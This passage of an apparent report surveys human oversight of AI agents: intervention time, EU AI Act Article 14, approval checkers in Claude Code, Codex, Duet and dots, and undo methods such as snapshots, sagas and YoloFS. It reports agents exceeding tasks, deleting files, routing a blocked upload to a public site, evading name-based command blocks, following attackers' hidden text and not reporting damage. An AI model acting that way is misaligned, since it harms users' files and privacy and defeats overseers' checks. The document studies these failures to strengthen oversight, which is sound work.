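Improving the buttons saves fewer emails here than improving the alert or the display, because the owner spends most of the minute noticing and understanding the problem. Even with all five improvements, 28 emails are lost. Designers can also reduce the total only so far. Drivers typically need a few seconds to take over from an automated car, and an inbox owner must also work out how the agent has interpreted its task.

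Other changes limit the damage without requiring the owner to react faster. An agent that deletes one email every five seconds deletes 12 in a minute. An agent that must ask again after every 20 deletions deletes at most 20 before it stops to ask, even if the owner is asleep. If deleted emails stay in a bin for 30 days, the owner has that long, rather than a minute, to notice and restore them.

The agent could also give the owner a veto window by announcing the deletion and waiting 60 seconds before starting. If the owner always needs exactly 60 seconds from the announcement to intervene, no email is lost. But if the owner needs 20 seconds half the time and 100 seconds the other half, the average is still 60 seconds, yet in the slower cases the agent deletes emails for 40 seconds and destroys 80. A window set to the average intervention time therefore protects the owner fully only when they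 intervene within that time.

A person cannot stop an email once it has been sent, however quickly they react, so any protection has to come before sending, as a hold, an approval prompt or an automatic block.

### What else the person needs

The time budget leaves out whether the person is in a fit state to act and wants to. Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed a broader test in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They give four conditions for effective oversight:

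- The person has enough causal power over the system and its effects.
- They have suitable access to the relevant facts.
- They have self-control, so they can act on their own judgment.
- Their intentions fit the role.

The owner of the inbox agent had too little of the first two. They learned of the deletions late, and by the time they could act, they could do nothing about the emails already lost. A reviewer exhausted by hundreds of approval prompts may lack self-control in this sense. An employee whose bonus depends on clearing requests quickly may have every fact and a working stop button but not the intention to use it.

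Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, which surely varies with the task. Their conditions are still useful for finding out why oversight failed. For example, if an employee is afraid to press a stop button, making the button larger won't help. Herrmann (2026) similarly argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that many employees will dare to reject an AI system's result only if their organisation's practices protect or encourage that decision.

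### Pausing and correcting

People who step in often don't want to stop the system completely. Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off an emergency braking assistant because a car joining the motorway in front of them could trigger it needlessly. Some then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes an intervention button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which it resumes and signals that it has done so.

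Herrmann defines intervention as a temporary change to what an automated system does, not a shutdown or a permanent change of settings. The taxonomy separates continuous real-time control, such as driving, from case-by-case decisions, such as whether a warehouse should reorder an item. In continuous control, the process carries on while the person thinks, so the person has to interrupt it or take it over. In case-by-case work, the person can reject or change a single decision if they act before the system carries it out.

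Herrmann divides both kinds into six levels according to mental effort:

1. Pause the process, or reject a decision until something changes.
2. Take over by hand, or correct the current decision.
3. Temporarily change the data, thresholds or rules behind it.
4. Make such a change as an experiment and watch the result.
5. Make a change that takes effect in a future period or for certain future cases.
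6. Change several processes or cases that affect one another.

A continuous assistant can require intervention in a continuous process and in a single case at once. The manager might tell the voice to be quiet, which is a level 1 intervention in a continuous process, and then correct the date in the message to the printer, which is a level 2 intervention in a single case. Telling the assistant "Don't contact any suppliers until Friday" is a level 5 intervention, which takes more thought because the manager has to predict which messages the rule will hold back.

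The levels suggest that a pause should take one word or one tap, because someone in mid-sentence can manage little beyond level 1. Harder corrections can wait until the call is over. Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, but did not test them on users and knows of no complete interface of this kind. Coffee machines and heating systems have single controls that come close, such as a "party" setting that expires by itself.

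### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written several of these needs into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
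- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The final words matter for agents. If the manager stops the assistant after it has cancelled the old delivery slot but before it has booked a new one, the brochures will have no delivery date.

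Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU safety laws, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, which include education and the administration of justice. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies common agents by what they do. Under its classification, a recruitment agent that screens and ranks applicants is high-risk, but a customer-service agent that processes refunds generally is not, unless it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance.

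The assistant in the meeting would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, even though it can email the printer without asking. The article's scope is also unclear. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. In June 2026, the Council of the EU approved a delay to the high-risk rules, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard that covers human oversight and were aiming to finish by the end of 2026. As of early 2026, Nannini and colleagues found no guidance on agents from the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models.

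### Doubts about the legal test

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that people overseeing fast agents can meet Article 14's demands. To use the abilities it lists, a person must be able to follow the agent's behaviour in real time, and someone must be able to halt or reverse its actions. In their account, a kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so designers have to specify those events in advance, which they often can't do for an agent in a novel situation. Rollback requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

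The objection to kill switches applies to automatic ones. A person can press a manual stop button for a reason nobody foresaw, but then the whole time budget applies, starting with the seconds the person takes to notice the problem. The objection to rollback is strongest for actions that reach other people, such as the email to the printer.

The Act also requires less of deployers, the organisations that use a system, than of its provider. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it when certain risks arise. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these duties do not clearly oblige the deployer to set up complex oversight measures. If this reading is right, a provider could design a good veto window and recommend two trained reviewers, and the deployer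 could still assign one busy employee. That gap would be serious because most of the time budget depends on who is watching and what else they have to do.

That employee may also take the blame. Critics call a person in this position a "liability sponge", who absorbs responsibility for failures they had no real chance to prevent. The company can say that a human approved the action, which protects the company but does nothing for the people harmed. Bainbridge had earlier described a similar job in control rooms, which was very boring but very responsible and gave operators no chance to acquire the qualities it required.

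Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible for the outcome and have fitting intentions. On this view, a reviewer who has 15 seconds for a check that takes a minute is not morally responsible for missing an error, whatever their job description says. That doesn't settle who is legally liable, but a court could use the time limit as evidence. If the log shows that the agent finished eight seconds after the alert, it would be hard to argue that the reviewer should have stopped it.

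One proposed answer is to regulate the controls themselves. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and found six recurring features that a regulator could require. They include a visible record of plans and actions, user-set rules for when the agent must ask, and controls for interrupting the agent or taking over. Marketing emails offer a precedent, since several jurisdictions require them to contain a one-click unsubscribe button.

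Feng and colleagues note that such features have limits. An interruption control is effective only if the system also properly handles actions already under way, by aborting them, finishing the current step or rolling back. Some agents have a "watch mode" that requires the user's direct supervision on sensitive sites such as banks, but a user can sit in front of the screen while thinking about something else. The visible record helps only if it matches what the agent is doing and isn't too long to read.

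They recommend that regulators start with features that companies have little commercial reason to build, and that evaluators check whether each feature works as expected. For a stop button, an evaluator could do part of this check simply by starting the agent on a long job, pressing stop at random moments and counting the actions that still take effect. That measures the last part of the budget. The evaluator also has to test people to find out whether an ordinary user would have pressed the button in time.

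## Published designs for approving, checking and stopping live actions

Anyone testing a stop button must first know what it is supposed to stop. The main sources for this are developers' papers, product pages and engineering posts, which are good evidence of what a company has built but weaker evidence of how well it works, because the company chooses what to test and which results to publish.

### Magentic-UI: an agreed plan and a guard on actions

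*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, assigns each step of a task to a specialist agent or to the user.

The user types a task. The Orchestrator asks a question if the task is unclear, then writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes or request a new plan, and the agents don't start on the plan until the user accepts it. If the agents need a new plan partway through, the user has to approve that too.

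In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a Surface laptop charger. The agent might plan to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it. The user can correct that line of the plan in a few seconds, but if they notice the mistake only after the purchase, they have to return the charger. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as program code, which would allow more complicated plans but make them harder for users to understand.

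While the agents work, the user can watch the agents' browser inside the Magentic-UI window, with an animated preview of each action. The user can pause at any point to change the remaining steps, or take control immediately by clicking in the browser. The interface then reminds the user to tell the agent about any changes, because it could otherwise resume with outdated information about the page.

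Users only have to approve some actions. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the software shows an approval prompt. Scrolling never is, so it goes ahead without one. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model judges whether the user needs to approve it.

The "maybe" label covers the hardest cases, since one click can turn a page and another can confirm a purchase. If the judge mistakes a purchase for a harmless click, the user never sees a prompt. The "always" label can cause unnecessary prompts because it applies regardless of content. Uploading a holiday photo triggers the same prompt as uploading the company payroll, and users who see many prompts about photos may stop reading the prompts.

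A short written instruction, rather than a calculation like Horvitz's, controls how often the agents ask for help. Under this instruction, the Orchestrator should do its best with the other agents before turning to the user. Mozannar and colleagues chose the wording by trying out the system, because they had no data showing when an interruption is right.

For the benchmark tests, the researchers removed the user from the team and had the software approve every action, so the paper's scores don't measure these safeguards.

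Magentic-UI works best for tasks with a clear beginning. In the project manager's meeting, tasks arise from what people say, and nobody has time to read a plan. The manager could still agree on limits beforehand, for example that the assistant may edit the launch plan but may not contact anyone outside the company. Magentic-UI similarly lets users list the websites its browser may visit, and it must ask before visiting any others.

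### Claude Code's auto mode: a checker in place of the person

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. This decline in scrutiny over repeated requests is a form of habituation. Users could avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes effort to set up and maintain. They could also turn off all prompts, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

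Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with an automatic checker, a separate model that allows or blocks each proposed action in place of the person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how it handles a tool call, which is the agent's request to run a command or use some other tool:

1. The user's own permission rules apply first. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code bypass the checker.
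2. The checker looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and allows the rest.
3. If it blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval prompts.

The designers also made some actions harder to approve. The checker is meant never to let the agent send code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own prohibitions, which apply even when one of their users asks for the action.

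The checker needs facts about the situation as well as the command. Uploading a team's code to a public store instead of its usual private one would leak it, so the checker looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted. It also receives the current state of the files before checking a command that could discard unsaved work. Anthropic gave the checker more of this context after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past it.

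In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The checker blocked this, and the user was asked what to do next. Trying another way is useful when it lets a blocked agent carry on safely, but here it nearly caused a leak, so the checker has to examine an agent's second attempt as carefully as its first.

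The limits of three blocks in a row and twenty in total bring the person back when the agent is stuck or the checker is too strict, but not when the checker wrongly lets harmful actions through. They can also take a while to trigger. If the checker blocked every second action, the agent would never have three blocks in a row and would reach twenty only after about forty actions. The return to manual approval also requires someone to be there. If the agent reaches a limit at two in the morning, it has to wait for its owner, possibly with a job half done.

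Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, except for users who had fixed a different setting. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week. The company based the August decision on an experiment in which the checker caught many more dangerous commands than people did, and on records of users approving almost every prompt. But it notes that these data come only from Claude Code. A checker that recognises destructive commands may be worse at recognising emails the user would regret. Even for programming, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

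OpenAI has built a comparable checker for Codex, its programming agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the checker's effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within a sandbox, without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The checker approved 713 of these and blocked 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the blocks and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

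The user answers 3 questions instead of 720. These counts don't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have stopped. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the ratios depend on the task and on how the user set up the sandbox.

Both checkers run before the action takes effect, so they don't depend on how quickly a person can intervene. For example, they can hold an email for as long as the decision takes.

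### GPT-Live: checking speech as it happens

A system can't hold back speech in the same way without stalling the conversation. The listener hears the first words of an answer while the model is still producing the rest.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safeguards for its July voice models check both the user's speech and the model's output during the conversation. When they detect potentially unsafe content, the system can steer the answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call. An interruption may prevent the worst of a harmful answer, but the user will already have heard the beginning.

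These checks are harder to build because other parts of ChatGPT are still built around turns. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain that the conversation display and parts of the analytics and safety systems work on separate messages from the user and the assistant. GPT-Live instead handles two continuous streams of sound, which may overlap, so a server has to convert them into messages.

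As sound arrives, the server uses partial transcripts and timing to estimate who has the floor. The text, timing and speaker of the newest message can change as more speech comes in. Once someone has held the floor long enough for the server to be reasonably sure, it makes the message final. An "mm hmm" from the assistant while the user is talking usually shouldn't become a separate message, but a substantial interjection often should.

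Committing too early breaks the conversation into fragments and may put them in an unstable order, but waiting too long delays the transcript and every feature that relies on it. OpenAI therefore keeps two versions of the conversation. The display uses the provisional version because it can correct text already on screen, while the analytics system waits for the final one.

Safety tools must also either use the provisional transcript or wait for the final one. Suppose a user says, "Send it to the printer," pauses, and adds, "once Anna has checked the date." A tool using the provisional transcript may miss the condition and treat the request as an instruction to send the message now. If the tool waits for the final version, it will detect the condition, but the background model may already have sent the message. A tool checking for consent could also wrongly conclude that the user agreed if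 the server briefly attributes the assistant's "okay" to the user.

Whether a safety tool should read the provisional or final transcript depends on what the tool does. A tool that flags conversations for later review can wait for the final transcript. One that interrupts harmful answers has to act on incomplete speech, so it will sometimes cut off a harmless sentence. For actions that can't be undone, a cautious design would let provisional text block an action but require final text to allow it. The user would wait a little longer for each action, which is probably acceptable for sending an email but annoying for turning down the music. Uberti and Malkani don't say which version each safety tool reads.

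For the launch, OpenAI mostly tested what the model said. It used difficult prompts, some taken from real voice conversations and others written to probe the limits of its policies, and checked whether the answers were safe. Human testers also tried to provoke failures involving self-harm, emotional reliance, impersonation and scams. The system card reports no test of whether the assistant speaks at a bad moment or takes an action the user did not want.

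At launch, GPT-Live had few ways to take such an action. It could not run code, and it had broad access to tools only through the models it delegated work to. OpenAI wrote that it would reassess the cybersecurity safeguards before adding more tools. Less than four weeks later, on 3 August, Uberti and Malkani described a newly launched ability to control the user's computer and coordinate agents through ChatGPT's desktop voice feature.

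When GPT-Live delegates work, the safeguards of the model doing that work apply. The work may continue after the call ends. OpenAI put conversation and delegated tasks on separate paths so that a slow task could not delay the conversation, and neither the system card nor the engineering post describes what happens to a task when the call ends. A manager who says "stop" during a meeting needs to know whether that stops the voice, the task or both.

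### Approval rules for Claude Duet, dots and Muse

Always-on agents often work while their owners are away and a spoken "stop" is no use, so their safety depends more on which actions they may take without approval. Anthropic has published fairly detailed rules for Claude Duet. The table combines accounts of these rules from Pogorelec's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) and DoNews' *Claude推出主动型Agent Duet，满脑子还是上班*, a Chinese article from October 2026.

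| Rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| Duet may act alone | Reading, drafting and preparing work |
| Duet asks first | Sending potentially sensitive messages, deleting information |
| Duet asks every time | Making payments, creating accounts |
| Duet may not act, even with approval | Using someone else's account, trading securities, moving money between bank accounts |

The same rules apply to routines that run in the background. Each approval prompt shows the proposed action, its destination and its content, including any recipients. Like the earlier brochure delivery prompt, it doesn't show why the assistant believes the owner wants the action.

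A separate check assesses whether each action matches the user's intent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes this as the checker from auto mode. Both the check and the approval prompt are separate from the model that does the work, so even if instructions hidden in a web page mislead the model, they can't answer the prompt for the owner.

The outright bans protect owners who approve things without reading them, because there is no prompt to click. They are also easy to understand, but they are inflexible. An owner who wants to move money between two of their own accounts has to do it personally.

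The rule about "potentially sensitive" messages is less clear. In a sample conversation on Anthropic's product page, the café owner tells Duet to send a slide deck to an investor. Duet drafts the email and asks for approval before sending it, which lets the owner check the wording. The sample shows no approval request for the message to the county. Both messages go to outsiders on the business's behalf, so an owner might struggle to predict which one needs approval.

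A separate classifier also checks Duet's outgoing messages and browser uploads for private information. Duet's instructions forbid it to share passwords, full card or bank account numbers, or government identification numbers, even if the owner asks. Health and financial details require explicit consent, but the owner's instruction to send them can count as that. If the classifier blocks a message, Duet can remove the private details and submit a new version for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier may miss private information or flag harmless messages.

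Owners can follow Duet's progress in a task list and give new instructions while it works. They can also disconnect an app to prevent further access, but Duet keeps what it has already stored in its memory. Pogorelec quotes Anthropic's concern that "too many requests teach people to tap through them", and the company says it will keep adjusting how often Duet asks for approval. Owners who have learned when Duet asks may therefore find that this has changed.

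OpenAI lets owners set more of the limits on what its AI agents, called dots, can do on their own. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "Custom Rules", with which users set their preferences, and a separate check that runs before a dot acts. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the owner can also review the work, change its direction and pause the dot at any time. Some decisions still go to the owner, either by default or because of a rule. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions.

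Custom rules let an owner express preferences that no developer could guess, such as never contacting a particular supplier. But the owner has to predict what will go wrong, and many people won't write rules until they've had a problem.

Dots have a firmer limit when nobody has given them work. They then look for ways to help using read-only tools, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, quoted in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026). A dot that misreads an email during this research can make a bad suggestion, but these tools don't let it change anything, so the limit doesn't depend on a model judging the situation correctly. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot noticed that an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it only after the tester approved.

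DoNews reports that Meta's Muse has a policy of asking before acting, a guard agent called Sentinel, a vault for login details and a "forget" command. It also reports that Muse wakes about every 30 minutes to check mail and documents, while Duet does so every few hours. Anthropic says Duet checks less often because constant checking would use up the owner's subscription allowance much faster. Less frequent checks also give the agent fewer chances to act or interrupt, though an urgent email may wait longer.

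Claude Meetings may be the closest product to the assistant in the project manager's meeting. Anthropic's *Release notes* list it as a beta for Team and Enterprise customers from 12 November 2026. Claude joins a Google Meet call as a visible participant, takes notes, answers questions and creates documents, whiteboards and slides during the call. The entry doesn't mention sending messages to outsiders, the step that caused the trouble with the printer.

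### Making room for people in the interface

In most of these products, the owner mainly approves or refuses actions during a task. Thinking Machines wants people to take a larger part. It says AI-assisted work still needs people, but they are being pushed out "because the interface has no room for them".

The company argues that people often can't specify everything they want at the outset, so they need to see some of the work, clarify what they meant and give feedback. With a turn-based model, their corrections arrive late. The company compares this to settling a crucial disagreement by email rather than in person. It also quotes another developer's report that a recent model's benefits were less clear when people worked with it interactively, partly because some found it too slow. The model did better on long tasks that it carried out alone.

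That account fits the argument, but we would expect the same if people simply disliked waiting for an agent. Trębacz and colleagues describe another way people drop out, in which users frustrated by approval prompts switch to a mode that removes the safeguards. These users have a role in the interface but don't want it, at least not if it consists of approving routine commands.

The argument is more convincing for corrections. A manager who can say "no, the fifteenth" while the assistant is changing the launch plan doesn't need a prompt about the date. But the manager can correct only what they see or hear, so a live conversation doesn't help with an email that a background model is writing unless the assistant mentions it in time.

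Thinking Machines reports two kinds of safety training. In the first, the company used synthetic speech to train its model to refuse disallowed requests firmly but in natural, spoken language, without refusing harmless ones. In the second, it used automatically generated attacks that continued over many turns to train the model to keep refusing in long conversations, where a user may gradually get a model to comply.

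Neither covers badly timed or unwanted actions. Refusal training addresses requests that the model should not fulfil for anyone. Moving a brochure delivery is an acceptable request, but the assistant wrongly inferred that someone had made it. A model that refused every dangerous request could still email the printer too soon.

The company measures timing as a capability. In one of its tests, a user asks for a reminder to breathe in and out every four seconds, and the model gets credit only if it says the right thing at the right time. Another benchmark, which is closer to the meeting, includes cases in which the user is talking to someone else. The model scored 77.8 on it, compared with 54.3 for the best competitor in the company's comparison. In a third test, the model watches a video and must answer a question at the relevant moment. Wrong answers lose marks, but a model that stays silent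 throughout scores only 25 out of 100.

These tests mainly assess whether the model notices a cue and responds well. To test for unwanted actions, researchers would need to give the model access to a real calendar or mailbox and let it hear remarks such as "So, the fourteenth, then", which are sometimes decisions and sometimes questions. They would then count the actions the user didn't want, including those taken a few seconds too early, and the useful actions the model failed to take.

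## Undo: what can be reversed and what cannot

Some unwanted actions matter little because the user can take them back. In *Giving Undo Attention* (1992), Gregory Abowd and Alan Dix treated undo as a person's intention rather than a function of the software. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi explain in *Alas I am Undone* (1996) that, on this view, a person uses undo to recover from an error, and returning to an earlier state is only a way of doing that.

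Designers of an undo command have to decide whose action it reverses, which state it returns to, and what happens to the work people have done since. The answers are much less obvious when a person and an assistant edit the same document together than when someone working alone notices a slip at once.

### Two writers in one document

Suppose a line of the launch plan reads "Launch: 12 May". The assistant replaces the tenth character, "2", with "4". The manager, who hasn't noticed, types "UK " at the start of the line, which now reads "UK Launch: 14 May". Then the manager sees the wrong date and asks for an undo.

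| What the undo does | Result |
|---|---|
| Reverses the latest edit, whoever made it | Launch: 14 May |
| Restores the line as it was before the assistant's edit | Launch: 12 May |
| Puts "2" back as the tenth character | UK Launch2 14 May |
| Reverses the assistant's edit, allowing for the three new characters | UK Launch: 12 May |

The manager wants only the last result. In *Moving Between Contexts*, Dix calls reversing the latest edit by anyone "global undo", and reversing a user's own latest edit "local undo". People editing together usually expect local undo. But here the manager wants to reverse someone else's edit, and local undo would remove the manager's own "UK " and leave the wrong date.

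Abowd and Dix worked out when software can reverse an earlier edit without disturbing later ones. If making edit *a* and then edit *b* gives the same document as making *b* and then *a*, the software can treat *a* as if it had come last and undo it. Text edits rarely meet this condition because each insertion shifts everything after it, so the software has to adjust their positions. For example, "replace character 10" becomes "replace character 13" after someone adds three characters in front.

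Prakash and Knister, in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, turned a similar idea into a working method for group text editors. Their software keeps a history of every edit, labelled with its author and time. To undo one edit, it moves a copy of that edit past each later one, adjusting its position in the text to account for them, and then carries out the opposite edit. It adds this reversal to the end of the history, so a user can undo that too. The same method can select every edit in one paragraph, or treat many small edits as a single action. A manager could use it to reverse everything the assistant changed after the customer mentioned the fourteenth.

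The method fails when later work depends on the edit. If the manager has corrected "14" to "15", the software can't bring back "12" without discarding the correction. Prakash and Knister's editor reports the conflict and leaves the text unchanged. Ignoring such dependencies can produce a state that never existed. In their example, one user doubles a circle's radius from 6 to 12 and another then sets it to 4. Undoing the doubling by halving the current radius gives a radius of 2.

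Even deciding what counts as a conflict took several attempts. The first version would not undo an edit if someone had later typed right next to it, which annoyed users who could see no reason for this. In a more permissive version, deleting two letters from "abcd" and then undoing the deletions could produce "acbd". Prakash and Knister solved this by giving each edit a lasting marker for its place in the text. Dix concludes in *Undo and History* that some "nasty cases" will always remain, so designers should concentrate on helping users make their own repairs.

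### Snapshots and version history

A snapshot is a copy of the state before an action. To undo the action, the software puts the copy back. This works without any understanding of what the action did, but it also erases everything anyone has done since.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested undo on text files that an agent had edited and another writer had then changed. Restoring the snapshot from before the agent's edit erased the other writer's work in all eight tests. They also tried a three-way merge, which uses the snapshot to separate the agent's change from later ones. The merge removed only the agent's change in all four tests where the two edits were in different paragraphs. Where both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

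Checkpoints are snapshots taken at intervals during a longer task. An AI agent's checkpoints need to cover its context as well as its files. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that information an agent retains can become stale after a restore. For example, the plan might again list the 12th while the assistant's notes still list the 14th, and the assistant could then book a caterer for the wrong day. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together, but keeps a record of the failed attempt for the agent to use on the next try.

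Version history lets a user return to any saved state. Programmers mostly use Git, in which each saved version is a commit. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, Git's usual command for undoing the latest commit restored the files and history in the ordinary case. But if a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. Checking first that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this.

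### Staging and delayed sending

With staging, the agent works on a separate layer, and the real files don't change until a person commits the result. Discarding the work is easy because there is nothing to reverse. But in a meeting, nobody else can see staged work. If the assistant staged its edits to the launch plan, everyone on the call would keep looking at the old version until the manager stopped to approve the new one.

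A delay before sending does much the same for messages. The right length depends on the message and on how fast the manager can react. The printer can wait until the call is over, so the assistant could hold the email about the brochures for half an hour. It could not wait that long to tell a late colleague how to join the call.

### Compensating actions

Database researchers developed compensating actions for jobs that run for hours or days. Normally a database locks the records a job uses until the job is finished, which holds up everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job into smaller transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and giving each one a compensating transaction, *C*. They called the whole job a saga. Either every transaction finishes, or the database stops after step *j* and works backwards:

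*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

Their example is an airline booking. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations, a saga adds one, and another customer then adds one more, making 82. To compensate for the saga's booking, the database must subtract one, leaving 81. Writing back the original 80 would also erase the other customer's reservation, just as restoring a snapshot loses a colleague's paragraph.

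The brochure delivery could work the same way. The assistant books the new slot, cancels the old one and then tries to arrange for someone to receive the delivery. If nobody is free, it rebooks the old slot before cancelling the new one, so the brochures always have a delivery date. But the printer may have given the old slot to another customer. The assistant can't make the printer give it back, so it may be unable to complete the undo, unlike a database, which can finish its own compensating transactions after a crash.

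### Sorting the actions in the meeting

The table applies these techniques to things the assistant might do during the call.

| Action | Best available technique | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Change the date in the launch plan | Undo that one edit, or use version history | Someone may have copied the wrong date |
| Delete an old draft | Staging or a snapshot | Nothing, if the copy is complete |
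| Email the printer | Delay before sending, then a correction | The printer may have acted on the first email |
| Move the delivery on the printer's website | Compensating action | A fee, or a lost slot |
| Say something wrong aloud | None, only a spoken correction | Everyone heard it |
| Tell the printer the customer's confidential budget | None | The printer knows it |

Waghmare and Sufi propose a similar scale for agents' tools, with five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. They call an action restorable only if the system has saved the whole earlier state, the agent or its user has the authority to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. By this standard, even the date in the plan may not count as restorable, because the customer has the document open.

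They drafted reversibility classes for 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable. These figures are rough, because when Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were for a harder-to-reverse class.

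A tool's name doesn't determine what a person can recover. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft and then reopened it, text in a simple box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a box with formatting was lost in all three.

### A study of 290 reports of agents misusing files

Most of the detailed evidence on undo for agents concerns files. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files between February 2024 and March 2026. They took 205 from GitHub, where programmers report faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

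The reports describe 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not been shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then checked its work.

Of the incidents and attacks with known outcomes, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so an owner can't rely on the agent to report that something needs undoing.

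Zhong and colleagues sorted the causes into three groups, which overlap:

- **The model**, in 168 reports. It misunderstood the goal, went beyond the task, ignored an instruction or followed an attacker's hidden text.
- **The harness**, in 218 reports. This is the program that carries out the model's commands. Many harnesses block commands by name, so an agent that can't delete a file with one command can often use another.
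- **User review**, in 105 reports. In 80 of them, actions ran without individual approval, often because the user had turned on "YOLO mode", a setting that stops the prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command that didn't reveal what it would do to the files.

These numbers show that prior approval fails when people switch it off, or when they approve a harmless-looking command without being able to see its effects. The numbers don't measure how often agents damage files or establish which product is safest. They also aren't evidence that approval prompts are useless, because hardly anyone reports a deletion that a prompt prevented.

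### YoloFS: staging and snapshots for file changes

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS, which sits between the agent and the computer's real files. It works in four steps:

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS puts any changes in a staging area, where the agent can use the changed files while the originals stay as they were.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
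3. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes for the user to inspect.
4. At the end, the user reviews what is left and commits or discards it. The agent can't commit its own changes.

Undo can't help once an agent has read a password, so YoloFS still asks for permission before the agent opens files in sensitive places. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

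The researchers tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a tool for checking code also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten cases and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight cases. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes because they seemed to fit the task. One script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which Claude Code took for normal practice. YoloFS still held those changes back, but a person would have had to spot the problem in the final review, and no people took part in the test.

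On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. The average number of requests to the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. OpenAI's Codex, using a sandbox, also averaged 0.4. The count includes only requests that stop the agent, so it leaves out the final review. YoloFS therefore replaces some interruptions with a check at the end, and nobody has measured how long that check takes or how carefully people do it.

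### Undo when the user changes their mind

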